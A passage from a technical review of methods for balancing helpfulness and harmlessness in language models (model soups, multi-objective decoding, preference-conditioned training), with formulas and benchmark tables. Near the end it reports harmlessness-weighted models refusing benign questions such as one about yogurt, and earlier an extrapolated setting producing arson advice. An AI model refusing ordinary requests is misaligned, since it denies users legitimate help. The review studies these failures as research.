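The method depends on two assumptions, which Rame and colleagues call working hypotheses. One is that the merged model scores at least as high on each measure as the same average of the two original models' scores. The other is that the merged models make up the whole Pareto front. Both are more plausible when the models share a starting point and training moves them only a little. Rame and colleagues proved that the hypotheses approximately hold for a simple family of reward functions, but offer no guarantee for real networks.

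The first assumption sets a low bar, because a coin flip between the two original models would meet it too.

In the early tests, the merged models did better than that. Using LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion parameters, Rame and colleagues compared merged models with models trained in a separate RLHF run for each weighting, on two summarization tasks. They measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a lower score is better, unlike with the usual hypervolume. The merged models scored 0.367 against 0.340 for the separate runs on news articles, and 1.176 against 1.186 on Reddit posts. These results are only weak evidence about harmlessness, because even in the tests of a conversational assistant, all the reward models scored whether an answer was adequate, so the objectives were unlikely to conflict.

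Zhou and colleagues tested soups on helpfulness against harmlessness by averaging two models trained with DPO on BeaverTails. MODPO consistently beat these soups at both strengths of the KL penalty. So at least on that data, averaging models worked less well than doing a separate training run for each balance.

### Why an average can miss the front

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, illustrate the problem with a "model" that has only two parameters, *x* and *y*, and two rewards:

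R₁ = −(*x* − 1)² − (*y* − 1)²

R₂ = −(*x* − 3)² − 4(*y* + 1)²

The first reward is highest at (1, 1) and the second at (3, −1). Both points are on the front because each maximizes one reward. The table gives the scores at these points and at some points between them.

| Parameters (*x*, *y*) | How to get there | R₁ | R₂ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | train on R₁ alone | 0 | −20 | −10 |
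| (3, −1) | train on R₂ alone | −8 | 0 | −4 |
| (2, 0) | average those two | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| (1.6, −0.26) | train on 0.7 R₁ + 0.3 R₂ | −1.96 | −4.13 | −3.04 |
| (2, −0.6) | train on 0.5 R₁ + 0.5 R₂ | −3.56 | −1.64 | −2.60 |

The average is dominated, because the policy in the fourth row beats it on both rewards. Because of the factor of 4 in R₂, moving *y* away from −1 lowers R₂ four times as fast as moving *y* away from 1 lowers R₁, so a good compromise keeps *y* closer to −1. The average depends only on where the two training runs ended, not on how steeply each reward falls around those points.

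Real networks add another difficulty, because they multiply parameters together. Suppose a signal that favours full compliance passes through two layers, and each layer multiplies it by one parameter. If both parameters are 1 in the helpfulness model, the signal adds 1 × 1 = 1 to the score of the fully compliant answer. If both are 0 in the harmlessness model, it adds nothing. The averaged model has 1/2 in each layer, so the signal adds 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, but an even balance would need 1/2. If the same happens to the signal that favours refusal, both signals are too weak in the averaged model.

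Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use a two-layer network of this kind to prove that averaging isn't guaranteed to give the best policy under the usual KL penalty. In their example, which has three objectives, no choice of averaging weights gives it. They also made two T5-large models incompatible without changing either one's output. An attention layer multiplies two groups of numbers, called queries and keys, so reversing the sign of both groups leaves their product the same. Doing this in the last two layers of one model before averaging it with the other made the front noticeably worse. Two models that each work well can therefore still average badly, but a shared starting point makes such a mismatch unlikely in practice, which is why the soups above worked.

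### Training on mixtures before averaging

Bone Soups, the method of Xie and colleagues, reduces the error by averaging models that are already compromises. One model trains on a reward that gives weight *b* to helpfulness and 1 − *b* to harmlessness, and the other trains on the reverse. To choose *b*, the researchers try 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 in short runs with a fifth of the usual training steps. The setting then enters through a converted weight λ:

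θ(*w*) = λ · θ₁ + (1 − λ) · θ₂, with λ = (*w* − (1 − *b*)) / (2*b* − 1)

With *b* = 0.6, a setting of 0.6 gives λ = 1, which returns the first model unchanged. A setting of 0.5 gives an even average. In the two-parameter example, that average is about (2, −0.58), almost exactly the best point for equal weights.

The method assumes that the best parameters move in a nearly straight line as the weight changes. This is more plausible over the short stretch between two compromises than over the whole distance between two extremes. But for settings outside that stretch, the line must also stay nearly straight beyond the two compromises. At *w* = 1 and *b* = 0.6, λ is 3, so the developer takes three times the first model minus twice the second. In the example this gives about (1, 0.06), far from the best point for R₁ at (1, 1). A *b* closer to 1 reduces this error at the ends but brings back the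 error in the middle.

The experiments on helpfulness and harmlessness used Llama 2 7B, Bai and colleagues' comparison data and two public reward models. Over eleven settings, Bone Soups reached a hypervolume of 1.24, against 1.06 for ordinary soups (higher is better). Part of the gain may come from an additional step, in which Xie and colleagues push the merged model further from the starting model by an amount they tune on separate data. This step improved the front. All the scores came from reward models.

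A comparison with separate training runs exists only for question answering, with the T5-large model. In that comparison, Bone Soups came close to multi-objective RLHF, which trains a separate model for each weighting, on all three pairs of objectives and surpassed it on two. A soup can surpass separate runs because real training often stops short of the optimum. Xie and colleagues found that a model trained on factuality alone ended up less factual than one trained mainly on factuality with some weight on other rewards, because training on the single reward was less stable and had to stop earlier. So the single-reward models combined in a soup may not be on the Pareto front.

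### Combining the outputs instead

Multi-objective decoding, the method that Shi and colleagues propose, leaves the parameters alone. It runs both models on the same text and multiplies their probabilities for the next token, after raising each to a power:

π₁(token)ʷ · π₂(token)¹⁻ʷ

The program picks the token that maximizes this product, adds it to the text and repeats. This is equivalent to picking the token with the highest weighted average of the two models' log-probabilities.

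For whole responses, a short calculation shows why the rule works. Training with a KL penalty gives π₁(*y*) = π₀(*y*) · exp(R₁(*y*)/β) / Z₁, and the same for π₂ with R₂. Raising the two to the powers *w* and 1 − *w* and multiplying them gives

π₁(*y*)ʷ · π₂(*y*)¹⁻ʷ ∝ π₀(*y*) · exp( [*w* R₁(*y*) + (1 − *w*) R₂(*y*)] / β )

The two powers of π₀ combine into a single π₀ because *w* and 1 − *w* sum to one. The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum, so if both original models are optimal, their combination is optimal too, at every setting and with no further training. Parameter averaging has no equivalent result, except in special cases such as models that differ only in a final linear layer, where averaging the parameters is the same as averaging the log-probabilities.

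The pyrotechnics example with three answers shows how multiplying the models' probabilities differs from choosing between the models by coin flip. With the uniform start and β = 0.1 used earlier, the helpfulness model complies fully 99.7% of the time, the harmlessness model refuses 99.7% of the time, and each answers cautiously about 0.25% of the time. A coin flip would keep the cautious answer at 0.25%. Multiplying the probabilities at equal weights raises it to 16%, because each model gives the other's most likely answer a much lower probability than the cautious one. That is exactly the share that training on the weighted sum would give, and the method can't raise it further because it reproduces the policy that a weighted sum selects, which favours extreme answers.

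#### Why the KL penalty matters

The proof needs the KL penalty or something similar. Shi and colleagues show that without one, no method that uses only the trained models can be reliable. Suppose the helpfulness model always complies, the harmlessness model always refuses, and two other answers are possible, one a good compromise and the other useless. Both models give these two answers zero probability, so a method can't tell from the probabilities which one is good. With a penalty, the models keep small probabilities on answers they hardly ever give, and a method can use these to find the compromise.

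Trained models are never exactly optimal, so Shi and colleagues also bound the resulting error. Suppose every log-probability in both models is within *E* of its optimal value, and the KL divergence from the starting model to each actual and optimal policy is at most *C*. Then the combined policy's KL divergence from the best one is at most 2e^*C* · *E*, which is about 0.54 when *C* = 1 and *E* = 0.1. The condition on log-probabilities is hard to meet because it covers every possible response, including very rare ones.

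Another problem is that the proof combines the probabilities of whole responses, while the program combines them one token at a time. Suppose both models are equally likely to begin with "Sure" or "Sorry", agree on how to continue after "Sorry", and continue in completely different ways after "Sure". Hardly any response that begins with "Sure" is then likely under both models, so combining the probabilities of whole responses nearly always produces one that begins with "Sorry". Combining them token by token makes the two openings equally likely. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that decoding by token may reduce performance.

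#### Results for decoding

In 2024 they tested the method on Llama 2 7B with separate models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. The table gives some of their results. It omits the humour scores, but the total is the weighted sum of all three scores.

| Weights (helpful, harmless, humour) | Decoding: helpful | harmless | total | Soup: helpful | harmless | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
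| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.40 | 1.16 | **0.75** | −0.11 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| one third each | 0.15 | 0.50 | **0.44** | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.21 | **0.37** |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.99 | −0.26 | 0.61 | 1.34 | −0.55 | **0.70** |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.60 | −0.84 | 1.19 | 1.73 | −0.92 | **1.27** |

Shi and colleagues highlight the gain of 12.8% at equal weights. Of the ten mixed settings they report, decoding did better in seven, and soups did better in the three in the table's last rows. In all five rows, the soup is more helpful and less harmless than decoding at the same weights, so the same weights can give different balances under different methods.

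When helpfulness and harmlessness were the only objectives, Shi and colleagues reported a clear lead for decoding over soups. The later comparison by Xie and colleagues, also on Llama 2 7B, found almost no lead, with hypervolumes of 1.08 for decoding and 1.06 for soups. On BeaverTails, with a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model, decoding generally beat soups but fell slightly short of MODPO, which trains separately for each weight. The evidence so far suggests that the theoretical advantage of combining outputs is real but small in practice. Combining outputs requires running both models for every token, but the models only need to divide text into the same tokens, whereas averaging also requires the same architecture and starting model.

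The formula allows *w* to go below 0 or above 1. At *w* = 2, the harmlessness model gets a weight of −1, which moves the combination away from that model's outputs. When Shi and colleagues raised *w* from 1 to 5 on the Alpaca model, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88. Asked for the best fuel for setting the user's parents' house on fire, the combination made enthusiastic recommendations. Soups with similar weights soon began repeating a single word. Anyone who offers such a setting to users would have to enforce limits on *w*.

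### Adding and subtracting changes

Two methods from 2025 work with changes in parameters and give up the rule that the weights sum to one. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness–Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, train four models with DPO. One learns to be helpful, and another learns the opposite from the same comparisons with the winner and loser swapped. The other two do the same for harmlessness. Subtracting the parameters of each "bad" model from those of its "good" counterpart gives a direction of change for each quality, *v*₁ and *v*₂. (The researchers call these preference vectors, but they are lists of parameter changes and not lists of weights.) The final model is

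θ = θ₀ + η₁ · *v*₁ + η₂ · *v*₂

where η₁ and η₂ are the strengths of the two changes. The formula assumes that the changes add up without interfering. A single setting could enter as η₁ = *w* and η₂ = 1 − *w*, but the main experiments set both strengths to 1, which no pair of weights summing to one can express.

These experiments used data from PKU-SafeRLHF and three base models. Reward models gave the following scores, where higher is better.

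| Base model | Helpfulness: vectors | Helpfulness: soup | Harmlessness: vectors | Harmlessness: soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | **1.385** | 0.456 | 3.585 | **4.757** |
| Llama 3.1 8B | **2.003** | 1.814 | 3.250 | **5.573** |
| Mistral 7B | **1.342** | −1.805 | 2.465 | **2.900** |

Neither method beats the other on both helpfulness and harmlessness in any row. Human raters saw a similar pattern. On helpfulness, the vector model won 77.5% of its comparisons and the soup won 38.4%, while on harmlessness the vector model won 52.2% and the soup won 58.6%. The soup also refused 18.9% of harmless factual questions, against 10.1% for the vector model. Each method appears at only one setting, so the two could have similar trade-off curves and be at different points on them. The soup also used reinforcement learning while the vectors used DPO, so the differences may not come from how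 the models were combined. The vector model did take much less time to train, at 4 hours on eight H100 processors instead of 31 for the soup.

Liang and colleagues also tried 25 combinations of strengths from −1 to 1 on the 8-billion-parameter model, and both scores changed fairly smoothly. This is better evidence that the strengths work as controls, but it does not show that the resulting models are on the front.

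PEO, short for Post-Training Extrapolation Optimization, starts with an ordinary soup and then goes further in the directions that training took. Liu (2025), in *PEO*, gives the formula, which for two objectives is

θ = *w* · θ₁ + (1 − *w*) · θ₂ + φ₁ · Δ₁ + φ₂ · Δ₂

where Δ₁ = θ₁ − θ₀ and Δ₂ = θ₂ − θ₀ are the changes made in training, and φ₁ and φ₂ set how far to extrapolate. The justification treats each Δ as one small step in the direction that most improves its objective, so that repeating part of the step should bring further improvement. The error in this approximation grows with the square of the distance, which makes it least reliable for large extrapolations.

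Liu trained on BeaverTails and compared PEO with soups on four base models and five sets of prompts. PEO scored better on helpfulness in all 20 cases and on harm in 18. On Llama 3 8B and Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless prompts, helpfulness rose from 4.22 to 14.58 and the harm score fell from −8.70 to −11.44, where lower is safer. Such large gains on both objectives look like an outward shift of the whole front.

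### The second number

The formula for PEO has three adjustable numbers, but one of them is redundant. Replacing θ₁ with θ₀ + Δ₁ and θ₂ with θ₀ + Δ₂ turns it into

θ = θ₀ + (*w* + φ₁) · Δ₁ + (1 − *w* + φ₂) · Δ₂

PEO has two free numbers, like the method of Liang and colleagues. The ratio of the two numbers sets the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, and their total sets how far the model moves from its starting point. In an ordinary soup, that total is always 1.

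When a developer combines output probabilities instead of parameters, the total of the two powers sets the KL penalty exactly. If the powers sum to *s* instead of 1, and the starting model's probability gets the power 1 − *s*, the result is the best policy for a penalty of β/*s*, so doubling the total halves the penalty. Shi and colleagues describe this rule for a single objective, and the same algebra covers a weighted sum of objectives. The rule is only approximate for parameters, but it suggests that PEO's higher scores come at least partly from a weaker penalty. A fair comparison with soups would hold the distance from the starting model fixed, or report it next to the scores as Zhou and colleagues did for MODPO and RLHF.

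The distance matters because average scores can rise while the mix of answers gets worse. In the three-answer example at equal weights, doubling the total raises both average scores slightly, from 0.48 to 0.49, but cuts the share of cautious answers from 16% to 6%.

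## How closely does one model trained on many preferences follow the front?

Merging and decoding methods train models at two fixed balances and rely on a formula for the others. A preference-conditioned model takes the preference vector as an input, so a developer can train it at many balances in a single run. Each training step draws a new weight *w*, gives it to the model with a prompt, scores the response for helpfulness (R₁) and harmlessness (R₂), and adjusts the parameters to raise the weighted sum of the two scores, usually minus a KL penalty. Training therefore maximises the average of this quantity over the weights drawn, so the model may learn rarely drawn weights badly.

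### Where the preference vector goes in

The simplest place to state the preference is the prompt. Lee and Cho's MAESTRO begins each prompt with a line such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a short description of each objective. Yang and colleagues' Rewards-in-Context (2024) uses target scores instead of weights. It labels existing responses with their reward-model scores and fine-tunes the model to produce each response when its scores appear in the prompt. The operator must then convert a preference into a pair of target scores, which requires knowing the range of each reward.

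Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, also write weights into the prompt, but they train on comparisons. Their method, MO-ODPO, samples two responses to a prompt, computes each one's weighted score, and applies the DPO loss with the higher-scoring response as the winner. Suppose response A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness, and response B scores 0.4 and 0.6. If the weight on helpfulness, *w*, is 0.3, B wins by 0.54 to 0.45. If *w* is 0.7, A wins by 0.65 to 0.46. The model can therefore learn from this pair to respond differently at different weights. If A beat B on both scores, it would win at every weight, and the model would learn nothing from the pair about how its responses should change with the weights.

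*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a prompt that contains a marker for each objective followed by its weight. Its method, MOC, adds a penalty when the average scores differ too much from the weights, so a helpfulness weight of 0.7 is also a target score of 0.7. In a toy task where an agent can fish or gather wood, MOC's results stayed close to the requested proportions, while separate weighted-sum runs mostly favoured one activity, much as the weighted sum jumped between refusal and full compliance in the three-answer example.

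Other methods use the preference vector to adjust the model's parameters. Most of them use low-rank adapters, which leave a large matrix of parameters frozen and learn a small correction to it as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, a rank-8 adapter requires training only 64,000 numbers instead of 16 million. Conditional Language Policy (Wang and colleagues, 2024) keeps separate parameters for each objective and averages them according to the preference weights, as a soup does, but it also averages them during training. Gupta and colleagues point out that an operator who serves users with different preference weights would have to redo the averaging for each query.

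Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, train just one adapter and let the weights set the strength of two of its parts. Each adapted matrix becomes

W = W₀ + (σ₁ · u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σ₈ · u₈v₈ᵀ) + *s* · *w* · u₉v₉ᵀ + *s* · (1 − *w*) · u₁₀v₁₀ᵀ

Each product uvᵀ is a pattern of changes to the matrix, and the number in front of it (a singular value) sets its strength. Eight patterns are the same for every preference, and the other two grow or shrink with the setting. The learned strengths σ were mostly between 0.00001 and 0.01. A raw weight such as 0.5 would have overwhelmed them, so the model learns a scaling factor *s* for each matrix. Every fixed factor the researchers tried made the front much worse.

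Zhong and colleagues prove that this training recovers the whole front if the model can represent the best policy for every weight and its policies can produce any distribution of responses. They consider these assumptions easy to satisfy. But the proof assumes that one set of parameters can serve every balance, which is the main doubt about using a single model.

LambdaMix, from Karouzos and Aletras (2026), in *Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters*, uses two adapters:

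W = W₀ + *c* · [ *w* · B₁A₁ + (1 − *w*) · B₂A₂ ]

where *c* is a constant. This is the formula for a soup of two adapters, but the adapters train together. At each step, the same *w* mixes the adapters that write the responses and weights the rewards that judge them. Both adapters can therefore learn from both rewards, and they get feedback on what they produce in combination.

A third option leaves the assistant itself alone. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, train a small language model that takes the preference vector as input and acts as a reward model for each next token. The assistant stays frozen, and the program chooses tokens from the product

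π₀(token) · *g*(token)^(1/β)

where π₀ is the assistant and *g* is the probability from the small model at the chosen weights. This resembles the decoding method of Shi and colleagues, with one conditioned model in place of two specialists. It also lets a model with 7 billion parameters guide one with 65 billion. On the larger model, PARM reached a hypervolume of 121.7, against 114.8 for two separately trained reward models used in the same way. On a 7-billion-parameter assistant it reached 113.4, and replacing its adapter with Panacea's singular-value design lowered this to 101.8.

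### Which preferences to train on

Lee and Cho tested drawing the weights from several Dirichlet distributions. With two objectives, Dirichlet(1, 1) makes every *w* equally likely. Dirichlet(5, 5) concentrates the draws around the middle, with about 96% between 0.2 and 0.8. Only 41% fall in that range under Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5), which produces more draws near the ends.

None of the three distributions worked on both pairs of objectives. Dirichlet(5, 5) gave the best front for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the worst for humour and helpfulness, where the front collapsed. Dirichlet(0.5, 0.5) recovered much of the humour front, though none of the three covered its hardest part. Gupta and colleagues similarly found that MO-ODPO worked best with a parameter of 1.0 on dialogue and 0.7 on summaries.

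An average can hide a badly served preference. Suppose a change to the model raises the weighted score by one point for 90% of the weights drawn and lowers it by one point for the other 10%. The average rises by 0.8, so ordinary training favours the change. MAESTRO instead looks for the model that does best under the least favourable distribution:

max over models, min over α, of the average of *w* · R₁ + (1 − *w*) · R₂, with *w* drawn from Dirichlet(α₁, α₂)

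The preference distribution starts as Dirichlet(1, 1), and training alternates between two updates. The first update draws eight preference vectors, generates and scores a response for each, and estimates *g*ᵢ, the rate at which the average weighted score rises with αᵢ. It then multiplies αᵢ by exp(−0.1 · *g*ᵢ), which shifts the distribution towards preferences with low scores. The first update uses each response's approximate rank within the batch instead of its raw score, so that a reward on a larger scale does not dominate. The second update draws preferences for 64 prompts from the new distribution and trains the model on them with ordinary reinforcement learning. Limits on α prevent the distribution from shrinking to a single preference.

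A weighted score can be low even when training has not neglected a preference. In the three-answer example, the best achievable weighted sum is 1 at either end but only 0.5 at *w* = 0.5, so even a perfect policy scores lowest in the middle. Lee and Cho found that scores near the centre were far below those at the ends and that the sampling concentrated on the interior. Targeting the gap between the model's score and the best achievable score would be more precise, but measuring that gap would require the separate training runs that the method is meant to avoid.

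The method still worked well in practice. The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on BeaverTails, with harmlessness and helpfulness as the objectives. The hypervolumes and lowest scores are averages over five training seeds.

| Method | Hypervolume | Lowest weighted score at any setting | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAESTRO | **10.59** | **0.76** | **8.95** |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.41 | at least 18.78 |
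| Rewarded soups | 8.79 | 0.29 | 18.53 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.32 | 20.37 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.02 | 20.12 |

MAESTRO's hypervolume varied by about 0.2 between seeds, so its lead over Bone Soups is unlikely to be due to chance. But Lee and Cho left out the extra step that pushes a Bone Soups model further from its starting point, because the published code tuned that step on data overlapping with the training set. Training a separate model for each of eleven preference weights took 101.94 GPU hours, or about 9.3 per model, which is about as much as one MAESTRO run. In the researchers' plots, MAESTRO's front matched or exceeded that of the eleven models.

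Some responses fall between refusal and full compliance. When asked what animals one can hunt for fun, the model gave an enthusiastic list with all the weight on helpfulness and refused with all the weight on harmlessness. With equal weights, it gave a list and advised checking local laws and getting a licence.

The model also seems to have learned to use weights in general. Lee and Cho took a model trained on harmlessness and helpfulness and changed only the prompt's opening line and descriptions to humour and helpfulness, then tried the reverse. The scores covered a range four to five times as wide as the same prompts produced in the model before this training. But the model may not use the weights fully. If a model ignored its weights, its training would reward each of two objectives at half strength on average, so the usual KL penalty would restrain it twice as much as it restrains a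 specialist. Weakening the penalty to match improved MAESTRO's fronts, as one would expect if the model partly ignored its weights, but those runs were also allowed to move further from the starting model.

On a summarization task, where the objectives were the quality of a summary and its faithfulness to the original post, MAESTRO's hypervolume of 1.478 was nearly the same as Bone Soups' 1.470. Many of MAESTRO's settings were dominated by others, probably because these objectives hardly conflict. The two reward models ranked pairs of summaries the same way 43.6% of the time, close to the 50% expected of unrelated scores, while those for harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on only 26.1% of pairs on BeaverTails. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO gave nearly identical summaries at every setting, but even separately trained models differed only slightly, so a setting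 that has no effect can mean that there is little trade-off between the objectives.

### What hypervolume hides

Hypervolume does not show whether a setting has any effect. In the earlier table of made-up policies, the front from A to D covered an area of 62. A single policy that scored 8 on both objectives would cover 64, although it would offer no choice of trade-off.

Karouzos and Aletras therefore report two other measures. The range is the difference between the highest and lowest average score on one objective across all settings. A reversal occurs when raising an objective's weight by one step lowers its average score. They test eleven settings, which makes ten steps, so randomly varying scores would produce about five reversals per objective.

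The table gives their results for Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF. The last column gives the number of reversals, first for helpfulness, then for harmlessness.

| Method | Hypervolume | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMix | **0.8735** | **1.931** | **1.982** | 1, 0 |
| Same design, trained only at equal weights | 0.8203 | 0.117 | 0.169 | not reported |
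| Weights in the prompt | 0.7760 | 0.300 | 0.379 | 3, 2 |
| Average of two separately trained adapters | 0.7426 | 0.510 | 0.726 | 3, 1 |
| MOC | 0.7102 | 0.190 | 0.152 | 6, 4 |
| Panacea | 0.6906 | 0.156 | 0.121 | 5, 5 |
| Starting model | 0.6850 | 0 | 0 | none |

The second row is an ablation, a version of LambdaMix with part of the method removed. The researchers fixed both the adapter mixture and the reward weights at 0.5 throughout training, then varied the mixture as usual in testing. The resulting model barely responds to the setting, but it has the second-highest hypervolume in the table, ahead of every rival method, because it gives good answers on both measures at every setting. A high hypervolume therefore doesn't show that the setting controls the trade-off.

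LambdaMix has both the largest area and a setting that works. At *w* = 0.4 it scored 5.501 for helpfulness and 8.622 for harmlessness. No other published method scored above 5.439 for helpfulness or 8.488 for harmlessness at any setting, so LambdaMix at *w* = 0.4 beat all of them on both scores. As a rough guide to the size of the ranges, under the usual formula for reward scores, a gap of 1.931 means that raters would prefer the more helpful answer about 87% of the time. With a gap of 0.300 they would prefer it 57% of the time, and few users would notice the difference.

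When the researchers varied only the mixture, the helpfulness range was 0.116, and when they varied only the reward weights, it was 0.138. Evidently, the model has to produce responses at a given mixture and get feedback weighted to match. If the reward weights are fixed, the model learns the same behaviour at every mixture, and if the mixture is fixed, it trains at only one mixture and has nothing to vary.

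A wide range does not guarantee quality. One task combined math problems with formatting instructions. On a 27-billion-parameter model, a method that routes requests between separately trained adapters had an accuracy range of 0.767 on this task, compared with 0.483 for LambdaMix. But the routing method had a lower hypervolume, because its extra range came from settings with worse accuracy.

Even when a model's average scores change in the expected order as the weights shift, its scores on a single prompt may not. Karouzos and Aletras asked the Qwen3.5-9B version of LambdaMix about manipulation techniques in marketing. With no weight on helpfulness, it declined and offered to discuss ethical marketing, scoring 4.7 for helpfulness and 10.6 for harmlessness. At equal weights, it explained how false urgency works and warned against fake countdown timers, scoring 5.7 and 5.8. With all the weight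 on helpfulness, it described price anchoring with an ethical caveat, scoring 8.0 and 7.8. Harmlessness should have fallen in the last step but rose by 2 points, so the equal-weight answer was worse on both measures than the one that followed. The model's average harmlessness scores had no reversals.

He and colleagues measure order differently, and their measure can miss reversals. For each setting, they compute the angle of the pair of average scores from a fixed reference point, then check whether the angles come in the same order as the weights. MOC scored 1.00, the maximum. But if raising the weight on helpfulness lowered the helpfulness score from 4 to 3.9 and the harmlessness score from 4 to 3, the angle measured from (0, 0) would still shift towards helpfulness, as requested.

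The weight in LambdaMix also doesn't set a fixed exchange rate between helpfulness and harmlessness. For each prompt, the method generates eight responses and divides each reward by its standard deviation across them before applying the weights. If the standard deviation is 2 for helpfulness and 0.5 for harmlessness, then at equal weights one point of harmlessness counts as much as four points of helpfulness. On another prompt, the ratio may be reversed. This scaling improved the helpfulness–harmlessness hypervolume on all four models tested, but with it, training at a setting of 0.5 does not target the point on the front where a fixed, equally weighted sum is highest.

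### Can one model beat a separate run for each balance?

Zhong and colleagues reported in 2024 that one Panacea model had a better front than eleven models trained separately, each for a different weight. This is possible because training can stop short of the best policy for a weight, as it did for the factuality model in Xie and colleagues' later study. No policy can have a higher weighted reward, after the KL penalty, than the best policy for that weight. Zhong and colleagues suggest that learning about one objective helps with the other, which they call positive transfer. Their evidence comes from a single configuration, an older 7-billion-parameter Llama model with one type of training, and they did not test the explanation separately.

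Later comparisons have weaknesses too. In a comparison by He and colleagues, MOC reached a hypervolume of 10.22 for harmlessness and helpfulness, against 9.05 for separate runs, but they tested MOC at eleven settings and trained only five separate models. Extra points can increase the hypervolume but never reduce it, so some of the gap may come from the number of points. Lee and Cho compared eleven settings of MAESTRO with eleven separate models, so their finding that MAESTRO matches or exceeds the separate models is better evidence, at least for models trained for one pass through the data.

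Karouzos and Aletras also trained five specialists with the same reward scaling. At equal weights, LambdaMix scored 5.586 for helpfulness and 8.487 for harmlessness, while the specialist scored 5.040 and 7.747. This advantage may not come only from training on many preferences, because LambdaMix has two adapters and each specialist had one. The ablation trained only at equal weights is a fairer comparison, because it is in effect a specialist with LambdaMix's design and training budget.

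The published numbers imply that, at equal weights, the ablation model trained only for that balance does slightly better than LambdaMix on the sum of helpfulness and harmlessness. Karouzos and Aletras convert each score to (score + 9)/18 and measure area from zero. The LambdaMix setting then scores about (0.810, 0.971), which covers an area of 0.787 and sums to 1.782. The ablation's eleven settings together cover 0.8203, so its best helpfulness times its best harmlessness must be at least that large. Every setting is within 0.007 of the best helpfulness and 0.010 of the best harmlessness, so each covers at least 0.80 on its own. Two numbers with a product of at least 0.80 must sum to at least 1.788, which is more than the LambdaMix total.

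That difference is too small to rely on without repeated runs. But the result removes the apparent evidence for positive transfer in this experiment, because the lead over the specialists appears even without training on other preferences. The lead probably comes from the second adapter. Training on many preferences gave the model a working setting with little or no loss of performance in the middle of the range. That is still worthwhile, since LambdaMix generated 32,000 responses in training and the five specialists needed 160,000.

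The case for training on in-between preferences is stronger when the alternative is combining finished models. When Gupta and colleagues averaged two specialists trained with online DPO, the resulting models reached the highest score on each objective and had a very wide front, but MO-ODPO offered better trade-offs. They attribute this to each specialist doing poorly on the objective it had not trained on. A conditioned model trains on both objectives together, except at the ends of the preference range.

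### The same methods in other hands

Each of these methods did well in the paper that introduced it. Several did much worse when other researchers rebuilt them.

| Method | In its own paper | In a later comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Panacea | Zhong and colleagues: hypervolume 915, against 517 for soups | Lee and Cho: 7.7, against 8.8 for soups |
| MO-ODPO | Gupta and colleagues: points spread evenly along the front | Lee and Cho: front collapsed, even after four passes through the data |
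| MOC | He and colleagues: perfect order across eleven settings | Karouzos and Aletras: reversals in ten of twenty steps |

The hypervolumes in different columns use different scales, so only the comparison with soups within each cell is meaningful. The later versions also differed from the originals. Karouzos and Aletras moved MOC and Panacea to a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Lee and Cho trained MO-ODPO with adapters on Llama 2 7B, while the original trained all the parameters of a PaLM 2 model for longer. They attribute the collapse to their own set-up, because a model learns nothing about the setting from most pairs if its two sampled responses rarely differ in the right way.

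Researchers may also tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, though Lee and Cho did try several learning rates for both Panacea and MO-ODPO. Nobody has yet run the same test on MAESTRO or LambdaMix. Karouzos and Aletras's version of prompt conditioning had a helpfulness range of only 0.300, but it did not include MAESTRO's adaptive sampling or its descriptions of the objectives. Their result is therefore weak evidence that putting the preference weights in the model's parameters works better than putting them in the prompt.

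### What the reward models can and cannot show

Most of these experiments used the same reward models for training and for scoring the final responses, so a model could appear to follow the front by exploiting the reward models' mistakes. Lee and Cho checked for this by rescoring the responses with reward models that no method had trained on. MAESTRO still had the outermost front on both dialogue datasets. Rewards-in-Context collapsed on both, probably because it learns to reproduce the scores of particular reward models.

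The second set of scorers also exposed a fault that affected every method. On Bai and colleagues' dialogue data, models set towards harmlessness refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The original harmlessness reward model gave these refusals high scores, but the new one gave them low scores. Under the new scorers, the harmlessness-heavy half of every front got worse on both objectives. A user who favoured harmlessness would therefore lose helpfulness without gaining safety, even though the setting worked as trained. The fault did not appear on BeaverTails, where the prompts are mostly harmful and refusal is often correct.

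Tasks with checkable answers avoid this problem. In the task that combined mathematics with formatting instructions, a program could check both objectives. On the 27-billion-parameter model, moving LambdaMix's setting across its full range raised accuracy from 47% to 95% and lowered compliance with the instructions from 98% to 75%. Neither measure reversed along the way, and no setting was dominated. This is the clearest demonstration that one number can move one model along a trade-off in order. But the conflict is partly artificial, because the answer had to appear between special tags, which are awkward to combine with an instruction such as writing the whole response as a single data object. No comparable test exists for harmlessness, which still depends on someone's judgement.

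The size of the effect also depends heavily on the starting model. With the same method and prompts, LambdaMix's harmlessness range was 4.94 on Olmo 3 7B but only 0.32 on Qwen3-4B, where three of the ten steps were reversals. Before training, Olmo's hypervolume was 0.37, against 0.62 for Qwen3-4B, so Olmo had much more room to improve on both objectives. Companies' assistants have already had extensive training in both, and are probably much larger than the models in these studies, most of which had between 4 and 27 billion parameters. Changing the setting may therefore affect them less on average, even if it still matters a great deal on the minority of requests where helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

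## Have dented fronts been found in language models?

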